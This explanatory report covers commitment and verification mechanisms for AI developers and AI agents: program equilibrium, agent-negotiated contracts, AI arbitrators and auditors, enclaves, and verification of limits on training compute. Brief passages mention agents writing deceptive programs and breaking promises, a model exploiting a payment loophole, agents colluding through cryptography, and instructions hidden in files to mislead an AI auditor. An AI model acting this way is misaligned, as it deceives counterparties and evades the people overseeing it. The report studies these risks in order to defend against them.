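The program above is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy stops the two copies from cooperating, even though a comment has no effect on how a program runs. So two companies whose engineers wrote the same rule in different words would end up racing.

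Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced matching text with mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot could find that proof and would cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and given enough time to search, both programs find it and cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with differently written versions of itself, and a program that defects cannot exploit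 it.

Proofs are much less practical when the other program is a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can analyse. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another until one reaches the 5% case and cooperates. Every program above it in the chain then copies that choice. Against a company that always races, Alder would still be careful 5% of the time. The racer would get 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

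Oesterheld's method does not extend easily beyond two players, because a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program draw a random step number and simulate the others only at earlier steps. Programs that share a source of random numbers can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but without a shared source, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain some of those outcomes.

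Language models can now read such code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. In a separate experiment, agents told to write deceptive programs did not do much better than their opponents.

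A program binds a company only in matters the program controls, which is the larger difficulty for Alder and Birch. Alder could submit a careful program and then race on computers it never mentioned. Program equilibrium is more useful for decisions that software already carries out, such as releasing a payment or granting access to a data centre.

### Contracts that AI agents write for themselves

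A contract can also change the payoffs directly. Suppose Alder and Birch agree that if only one of them races, it will pay 2 to the other. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, racing against a careful rival now brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from being careful. Being careful against a racer brings 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from racing. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, as long as something makes the racer pay.

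*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts of this kind with three other ways of supporting cooperation among six language models. Without any of these, the models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. Contracts worked best, along with mediators that chose moves for any player who delegated to them. Repeated play helped much less when the models kept changing partners. In a simulated population where strategies that earned more became more common, cooperation increased under these arrangements. This suggests that competition between agents need not erode cooperation.

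*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents draft the terms of their own contracts. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a small board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player had red chips and the other blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to use their chips for each other's moves later, but on average they failed to keep 32% of these promises, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The figure ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

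Some pairs could first negotiate a contract that the game enforced. The form of the contract turned out to matter a great deal. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in these shares of games:

| Type of contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Structured terms that software carried out | 79% |
| Ordinary conversation that an AI judge interpreted at each move | 46% |

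The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few. Agents with a conversational contract were more likely to assume it covered everything they needed, and they made fewer further trades. On boards where one player could finish alone, the software contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not measurably raise the stronger player's. A company in Alder's position might therefore see little reason to sign. The models were much weaker than the best of 2026, and most played each board only once with each type of contract.

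Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a test of whether AI agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, by the project's leader, Marro, reports that they can. The agents wrote their agreements as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and move money when certain conditions hold. Marro says agents can complete in seconds negotiations that take people months, though he gives no figures for how often they succeeded. He also says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement. That may be true of money on the blockchain, but a smart contract can enforce a company's promise to stop training a model only if someone supplies information on whether the company has really stopped. The same tools could make threats binding just as easily.

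*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) tries to extend automatic enforcement to actions outside the blockchain. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It can act only through a secure program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a €300 fee in escrow. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

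When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the booking fails. Once the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. This prevents the trick that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the catering games, because the customer no longer controls the last payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

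Neither party has to trust the other's agent, but both have to trust the Airlock's software and its information about the world. They also have to write their terms accurately, because the contract will enforce them even if they are wrong. A hotel rating needs judgement, so the parties choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and accept whatever rating it gives. Alder and Birch would have to define a pause precisely enough for a machine to check, including whether small experiments count.

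### Disputes and AI arbitrators

Most agreements leave something open, so people need a way to settle disputes about them. Forethought argues that the risk of expensive arbitration now puts many deals out of reach, and it describes an AI arbitrator that people could name in a contract before anything goes wrong. It would work in five stages:

1. **Reading the agreement.** The system extracts the main terms and asks both sides to confirm its interpretation. It can also point out unclear or unenforceable clauses before they sign.
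2. **Gathering evidence.** If a dispute arises, the system collects documents, messages and transaction records, interviews each side, and accepts further evidence.
3. **Judging.** It works out how the case looks from several points of view, including legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own position. It simulates a debate where they conflict, decides what is fairest, and explains its reasons.
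4. **Payment.** The decision releases money from escrow automatically. Anyone who appears to have submitted fraudulent evidence pays a small extra penalty.
5. **Appeal.** For a small fee, either side can add evidence and have the system look again in more depth. For a larger one it can bring in human reviewers, and it can ultimately go to court.

Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of the first three stages, but that their judgement may not be good enough when the stakes are high. The models also struggle with conflicting digital evidence about physical events. If Birch's logs show idle machines and a former employee says they were running, the arbitrator has to decide which to believe. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small or purely digital disputes, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one and comparing their decisions.

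Commercial use has begun with similar caution. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. These cases suit AI because there are no witnesses to question. Both sides must agree to use the AI, which assesses the claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final award. This review protects the parties from obvious mistakes but keeps some of the cost and delay that Forethought hopes to remove.

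The human also helps to make the decision enforceable. An arbitrator can't force a loser to pay, so the winner may have to ask a court to enforce the award. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries generally enforce arbitration awards made abroad, but they can refuse if, for example, the procedure was unfair or the award conflicts with public policy. Some laws assume that the arbitrator is a person, such as French law, which lets only a natural person arbitrate a domestic case. A loser could challenge an award that software made alone, and might also challenge one that a human signed without reading.

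Automatic payment from escrow means the winner doesn't have to collect from an unwilling loser, although a court can still order the winner to return the money. Forethought is unsure how hard it will be to fit AI arbitration into existing law, and expects people to distrust such contracts until courts have tested some of them. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who can be held liable for a breach. The people or companies behind the agent may be liable, so anyone who signs a contract with an agent needs to know who is behind it.

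### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The test that Marro described was a preliminary project for a much larger programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) sets out a £49.8 million effort to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with others they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which explains the thinking behind it, divides an agent's work into four steps. One of its examples is a borrower who wants to show a lender their financial history and be sure that the lender deletes it afterwards:

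1. **Gathering requirements.** The agent turns the borrower's vague wishes into a precise policy, such as which records the lender may see and for how long.
2. **Negotiation.** It agrees a shared policy with the lender's agent, which may need to keep a record of the final decision.
3. **Security reasoning.** It chooses or designs a procedure that enforces the shared policy, using cryptography or protected hardware.
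4. **Report.** It gives the borrower a short statement, with evidence they can check, that the lender saw only the agreed records and then deleted them.

ARIA expects to concentrate on the second and third steps. It hopes to make progress even with agents that are unintelligent or do not share their users' aims, since a good security procedure should limit the harm a bad agent can do. It also acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might use that skill to conspire against people.

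ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has three tracks. One funds open-source tools, and another funds fundamental research, such as proofs about what secure communication between agents can achieve. The third is a public testing ground called the Arena. According to the programme's website, it will be a physical space in Britain where AI agents run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. Agents will earn points both for completing their tasks and for obeying their security policies, so an agent cannot win by refusing every risky deal. The prize fund is several million pounds.

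ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page, but now expects it to open in early 2027. The Arena should produce much better evidence than experiments with board games and fictional catering firms, because skilled opponents will try to break the agreements for money.

### Promises with no court above them

Escrow works when the parties can deposit more than they would gain by cheating. If Birch could gain $10 billion by breaking the pause and an inspector would catch it half the time, it would have to deposit more than $20 billion. A large company might manage that. But if Birch believes that winning the race would give it control of the whole industry, no deposit it can afford will be enough. It may also expect to become too powerful for anyone to punish.

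Governments can escape their commitments even more easily. Any bank, data centre or arbitrator that holds the deposit is on some country's territory, and that country can seize the deposit or change the law. International courts do not solve this problem. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in the country's waters. The United States rejected the ruling, then used its veto, which China also has, to block a United Nations Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

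Even when no court has authority over them, rivals can make cheating less tempting by dividing a deal into small steps. Alder could supply computing time one week at a time and stop as soon as Birch broke the pause, so Birch could never take more than a week's supply without keeping its side of the deal. This works as long as Birch values the remaining weeks more than what it could gain by cheating now. If a few weeks of secret training could give Birch a decisive lead, the arrangement fails, because Birch would then have no further use for Alder's computers.

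## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Suppose Birch has promised not to train any new models for 90 days, and Alder wants to check. An inspector who could enter every room and read every file would soon know whether Birch was keeping its promise, but would also learn how Birch trains its models, which Alder would like to know. If Birch shows the inspector only a few rooms and some of its logs, its methods stay secret, but Alder can't rule out training somewhere else. Birch may therefore refuse a thorough inspection even if it is keeping its promise, and Alder can't tell whether Birch is protecting its methods or hiding a violation.

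Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements on AI. Inspectors can have secrets too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A company that saw the questions early could also train its model to pass.

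Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen. Software may suit the job better, because both sides can read its code beforehand and erase its memory afterwards. Forethought hopes for AI arms inspectors that rivals could trust not to leak secrets. These inspectors would be one use of structured transparency, which lets someone learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else about the underlying data.

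### How an AI auditor would work

In Forethought's sketch, two organisations hire an AI auditor together. For Alder and Birch, the process would have five steps:

1. The companies agree on the questions. One might be whether Birch used more than 1,000 chips for training at any time in the past week.
2. Birch opens all its records to the auditor, including job schedules, electricity bills and staff messages. The auditor asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
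3. The auditor lists possible explanations and looks for evidence that would tell them apart. If Birch's chips were idle, for example, its electricity use should have fallen.
4. Both companies receive the same report. It gives the answers and says how good the auditor's access was, including any sign that somebody tried to distort the result.
5. The operator deletes Birch's data from the auditor's servers.

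The assessment of access is essential, because "no breach found" means little if Birch withheld half its logs. But it can also give away secrets. If the assessment includes a complaint that Birch withheld records from its Nevada site, Alder learns that the site exists. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a simple scale in advance, such as full, partial or poor access.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if Alder asks enough questions. Alder could ask whether Birch's newest model took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, then ask again with a different amount. Twenty such questions are enough to identify one value out of a million. Birch should therefore limit the number of questions and refuse any that the deal doesn't require.

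Forethought considers confidential auditing one of its harder proposals, because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It suggests starting with ordinary business. A company could show investors that it is financially sound without disclosing its detailed accounts, or show that its goods are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers.

In the simplest version, Birch has to trust the auditor's operator not to copy its data, and Alder has to trust that Birch hasn't tampered with the auditor. Special hardware and cryptography can replace some of that trust.

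### Enclaves, proofs and deletion

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's owner cannot read. Birch would encrypt its records before sending them, and the processor would decrypt them only inside the enclave. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer a version of this called confidential computing. Users still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the enclave. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial secrets but not state secrets, since its designers did not build it to withstand the great powers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced state.

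Both sides also need to know what is running inside the enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Alder and Birch can compare this fingerprint with that of the code they inspected. This proof, called attestation, shows that a genuine chip is running that code, but not that the code does what they hope. The gap is large for an AI auditor, because attestation can establish which model is running, but nobody can tell from the model's billions of internal numbers how it will judge a doubtful log.

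A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana can always tell whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he never learns which is red.

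Birch could use far more elaborate mathematics to prove that the jobs in an encrypted log used less computing power than an agreed limit, without revealing any of them. Alder would not have to trust a chip maker. But the log might be false, and proofs about long computations take a lot of computing power to produce. ARIA sees a choice between secure hardware, which is practical now but offers weaker guarantees, and advanced cryptography, which is not yet practical for many uses.

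Birch could also try to rewrite its log after learning what the auditor will ask. To prevent this, Alder can demand that Birch hand over a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the log, at the end of each day. The commitment reveals nothing about the log's contents, but an auditor can later use it to check that the log hasn't changed. It can't show that the log was accurate in the first place.

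Deletion is harder to prove, because nobody can rule out that a copy of a file exists somewhere. But a checker can test whether a particular machine still holds the file. One method is to send the machine enough random data to fill its entire memory, then ask for the data back. If the machine returns all of it correctly, it had no room to keep anything else. This fails if the machine has hidden memory or sent out a copy earlier, so the file should also stay inside an enclave whose code cannot export it.

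These techniques have worked on a small scale. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could inspect the code together and run it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another.

### Showing an idea without giving it away

An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes solving this problem with AI agents and enclaves.

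Suppose an invention would be worth 100 if a buyer invested in it and 40 if the inventor developed it alone. In the model, a buyer who learns the idea can take it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40, and the buyer gets nothing.

Each side sends an AI agent into an enclave, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor's agent explains the whole idea, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent walks away, the program deletes everything. Working together adds 60 to what the inventor could earn alone. If they share this equally, the buyer pays 70 and each side ends up 30 better off.

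A zero-knowledge proof would be less useful here because the buyer may not know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, buys it expecting a forklift, and receives an elephant. An agent that saw the whole product would have noticed. Sometimes the fact that something is possible is also a valuable secret. During the Second World War, news that the Americans had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

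The scheme assumes that stealing the idea from the enclave is unprofitable. The parties can divide the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that several would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each thief has an even chance of being caught, and catching one exposes them all and costs each $10 million. A single provider then has no reason to steal a secret worth up to $10 million. If the theft takes three providers, they escape only one time in eight and have to share the proceeds, so stealing is unprofitable for secrets worth up to $210 million. This reasoning fails if the thief is a government that nobody can fine, or if the secret could decide the AI race.

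The agents must also be able to judge the idea's value, but they can make some mistakes because the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one of the paper's illustrations, a budget lets the buyer tolerate errors 50% larger before it expects to lose money. But the model assumes that errors don't grow with the complexity of the invention, and the most original ideas may be the hardest to value.

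In theory, an inventor's agent should reveal everything once it knows the enclave is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave this role to ten language models and had another model score how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The models averaged 0.30 when told there was no enclave and 0.45 when told there was one. A valid attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

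The agents recognised a warning, but a claim of security without proof had almost as much effect on them as one with proof. Three of the ten revealed less after seeing a valid proof. Ordinary software could check the attestation and start the talks only if it passed, so the agent would not have to judge the proof itself. The agent would still need to act on the result, and Bottazzi and Park did not test whether clearer instructions would be enough.

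### Checking an agreement on AI development

Anyone checking an agreement to limit AI development has to establish that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and that there are no secret ones. Most proposals focus on computer chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced AI needs these chips and that their large-scale use is detectable. The computing power used for training has doubled about every six months for the past decade.

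*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use several at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

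Network taps would address the problem of false logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that captures all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips for later checking. In a plan by Harack and colleagues, devices on the network would produce commitments to this traffic. Birch would later take the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Software there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and test whether the work obeyed the rules, without letting either side read the other's secrets.

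The software could also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs. If Birch said some chips spent Tuesday answering customers' questions, repeating part of that work should give the same results, if engineers can control the small random differences between runs. An auditor would then add up the hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If verified work accounts for all but a few thousand of those hours, too few remain for a large secret training run. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

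Power sensors would reveal less about the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a model to recordings of one chip's permitted work, to flag anything else. The model caught nearly all the prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

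The method depends on an honest reference recording. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, so the inspector at least knows something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training. Kimpson also did not test the method against an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it.

None of these devices can monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect finding such sites to be the weakest part of any agreement. They estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but detection gets much harder below that size. Even a site several times larger might go undetected if its owner is trying to hide it. The 10,000-chip figure comes from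 a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Sales records also help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing twice a year, using this formula:

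operations = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set training limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site of this size could therefore break the strictest limit within days, but would take years to break the loosest. Better algorithms will achieve the same results with less computing power, so a limit that is easy to police now may soon be too loose to prevent the danger.

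The main studies give these estimates of readiness:

| What is needed | When it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections of data centres | Now, if the owners allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps after several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it | Scher and Thiergart |
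| New security features inside chips | Several years, including time to replace older chips | Harack and colleagues |
| Reliable checks on rules for data centres | Not now, but within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Detailed rules for AI weapons | Only limited checks even after five years | Harack and colleagues |

Most of these periods begin only when serious work starts, and some of that work is now under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the company, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo would gain from demand for such systems, so Lucid's published failures may be more useful evidence.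 In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended a national consortium to develop these tools, with prizes, shared test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a limited pause, because a chip without power can't train anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would move most AI chips into monitored sites, where inspectors could confirm which ones were switched off. It also cites an estimate that ideal ways of monitoring chips would take two to five years, though less secure versions could be ready within months. Alder and Birch could switch off the chips they don't need during the 90 days and have inspectors confirm it, but the chips that serve their customers would need the harder checks.

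### When the auditor is wrong

Suppose an AI auditor makes 1,000 checks, five of which involve a real breach. The auditor detects 90% of breaches and wrongly raises the alarm in 2% of the other cases. On average it gives 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 true alarms and 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 false ones. Although it is right in about 98% of checks, fewer than one in five of its alarms is real. If Alder resumed racing at the first alarm, it would probably abandon the agreement over a false one.

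Checking the flagged cases a second time, with the same error rates, would leave about four true alarms and 0.4 false ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be real. However, the auditors would miss about one of the five breaches, instead of half of one. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but two copies of the same model reading the same forged log will probably make the same mistake. It would be better to use different evidence for the second check, such as a power reading or a visit from a human inspector, before anyone withholds a payment or calls in an arbitrator.

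Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. That rate is tolerable for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses many chips at once, but somebody would have to test how much hidden training that rule would miss.

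Critics can fairly object that AI auditors are not ready to decide whether a rival has broken a treaty. The agents in Bottazzi and Park's experiment could not use proof of security consistently, and Forethought says auditors must be much more reliable when an institution is manipulating its records, possibly with its own AI. Birch might fake a convincing set of messages, or hide instructions to the auditor in a file. One of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether the organisation it is examining is real or fake.

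These weaknesses are a reason to limit what the auditor decides. In the example, it narrows 1,000 cases to about 24, which people could examine properly. The companies could also plant breaches in test records to measure its error rates. That would reveal obvious failures, but the auditor might still miss a trick the testers hadn't thought of. Kimpson notes that in earlier studies, classifiers that identified training with 97–98% accuracy did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Until auditors do better in such tests, a clean report should count as one piece of evidence alongside inspections and whistleblowers.

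### Checking what public institutions say

Citizens have a similar problem with their own institutions. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon computer system wrongly showed money missing from their accounts. Forethought argues that better oversight could have prevented these prosecutions. Freedom of information requests can help, but an uncooperative institution can evade them, and public inquiries are slow and expensive.

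Forethought proposes comparing institutions' public claims with their internal records. In the simplest version, an oversight body that already has access to the records uses AI to read far more of them than it otherwise could, and people review the most serious discrepancies. If a hospital announced that it saw 95% of emergency patients within four hours, the AI could check the claim against the hospital's admission records.

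A more ambitious system would check compliance continuously. Institutions would regularly deposit their records in a secure environment where no person could read the full set. Software would collect each new press release, budget and official filing, compare it with the records, and investigate any mismatch. It could publish summaries for citizens and pass serious cases to human investigators without releasing the confidential data.

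Forethought thinks AI can already do the basic comparison fairly reliably but may not yet be able to keep false alarms very rare across huge numbers of records. A mistaken report could defame an official, and an opponent could use a department's ordinary errors to ruin its reputation. Forethought suggests letting the accused submit further evidence and testing the software on now-public internal documents from old cases, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

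Continuous checks would probably need a new law, because they would give oversight bodies much more data than they receive now, and institutions may resist handing it over. Forethought therefore recommends starting with bodies that already have the legal power to see the records. In the United States, for example, an agency's inspector general could use AI to check whether the agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public. Good results might help persuade legislators to allow broader checks. A law for continuous checks would also have to specify which decisions officials must record, since software can't compare a public statement with an unrecorded conversation.

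## AI designed to increase what people can do

An auditor's report helps only if its readers can judge what to do next. Birch's chief executive has to decide whether an alarm justifies ending the pause, and a voter has to decide whether a hospital's false claim matters. Human-empowering AI would help people make such decisions and act on them, but writers use the term in different ways. Some mean AI that stays a tool under human direction. Some mean an assistant that improves its user's judgment, like the angels-on-the-shoulder that Forethought describes. Others train AI to raise a mathematical measure of how much a person can bring about. A system can fit one of these descriptions but not another. For example, a chatbot can obey every instruction while making its user worse at judging what to ask for.

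### Tools under human direction

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines tool AI by a system's autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo is superhuman but only at Go. He would allow systems like these, take great care with any that combine two of the properties, and build none that fully combines all three.

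Aguirre also wants people to keep meaningful control, which means making the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, he wants its developers to guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee would give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend such proofs to much larger ones.

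He admits that cures for diseases would take longer without more powerful AI. He argues that humanity can wait until such AI is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, though people who die in the meantime will not.

Being able to control an AI does not by itself make anyone more capable. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger, but people can control a tool without knowing what to use it for. He therefore also proposes assistants with a fiduciary duty to their users, like a lawyer's duty to put the client's interests first. Such an assistant still needs a way to work out what those interests are.

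### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that does not depend on a person's goals. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about later states of the world. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

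empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *A*, of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the person's next few actions and *S* is the state of the world afterwards. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between them, which is how much learning *A* would reduce an observer's uncertainty about *S*.

Suppose Mara stands in a corridor with four unlocked rooms and chooses each equally often. An observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, meaning two yes-or-no questions would identify the room. Learning which way she walked removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant unlocks a door to 12 more rooms, her empowerment rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. But if a machine dropped her in one of the 16 rooms at random whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, because her actions wouldn't affect where she went.

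The assistant can help in this way without knowing which room Mara wants. If an assistant guessed that she wanted the kitchen and led her there when she was looking for the exit, it would be useless or even harmful.

However, options nobody wants count as much as any others. If the 12 extra rooms are all broom cupboards, opening them still adds 2 bits. Opening one door to a library would add only 0.3 bits, since log₂ 5 is about 2.3. An assistant that could do only one of these would open the cupboards. Its designers could treat all the cupboards as a single state, but then they would have to decide which differences matter to Mara, the kind of guess they were trying to avoid.

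In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained assistants to increase a human's empowerment instead of inferring the human's goal. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so they used a substitute based on how widely outcomes vary when the person acts at random, and tested the method on people operating a simulated machine by remote control. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, rather than how much the best possible behaviour could. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but most of this early work still used simple games and small grids.

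### A measure for many imperfect people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure on goals, though without asking which goals anyone has. For everything a person might want, their AI system, which they call a robot, estimates the probability *V* that the person would get it by trying. With the setting they recommend, the person's power is:

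power in bits = log₂ (the sum of *V*² over all possible goals)

If Mara can reliably reach any of 16 rooms, her power is 4 bits, as before. If faulty locks let her reach the room she wants only half the time, the sum of the squared probabilities is 16 × ¼ = 4 and her power is 2 bits, the same as with four reliable rooms. Squaring the probabilities gives the robot a reason to make her options more reliable.

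The probabilities are for a fallible person, who acts partly from habit, makes mistakes and may misjudge what others will do. This stops the robot from adding options endlessly. Suppose Mara is 11 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular one of the others:

| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power if she never made mistakes | Her actual power |
|---|---|---|---|
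| 2 | 92% | 1.0 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 40 | 22% | 5.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

Ten options are best for her. A robot that maximised the 2005 measure would offer as many as it could.

To cover many people, the robot gives each person a penalty of 1 divided by their effective number of options, and tries to keep the total low. If Mara and Ben have two options each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves Mara with only one option, her penalty alone becomes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options Ben gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the setting partly for this reason.

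The protection weakens in a larger group. With three people who have two options each, the penalties total 1.5. If Mara loses her choice while the other two go up to five options each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the robot would make the trade. Designers can prevent this by raising each penalty to a higher power. Under a rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would take a power of about 20. At that setting, the robot's decisions would depend almost entirely on the people with the fewest options.

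The only experiment so far is small. In the 2025 paper, a simulated human on a grid had the goal of reaching a square behind a locked door. The robot had no information about that goal, and its only aim was to increase the human's power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single simple layout with no real people. The 2026 paper derives the measure of power from stated principles and works out how such a robot should behave, without further experiments.

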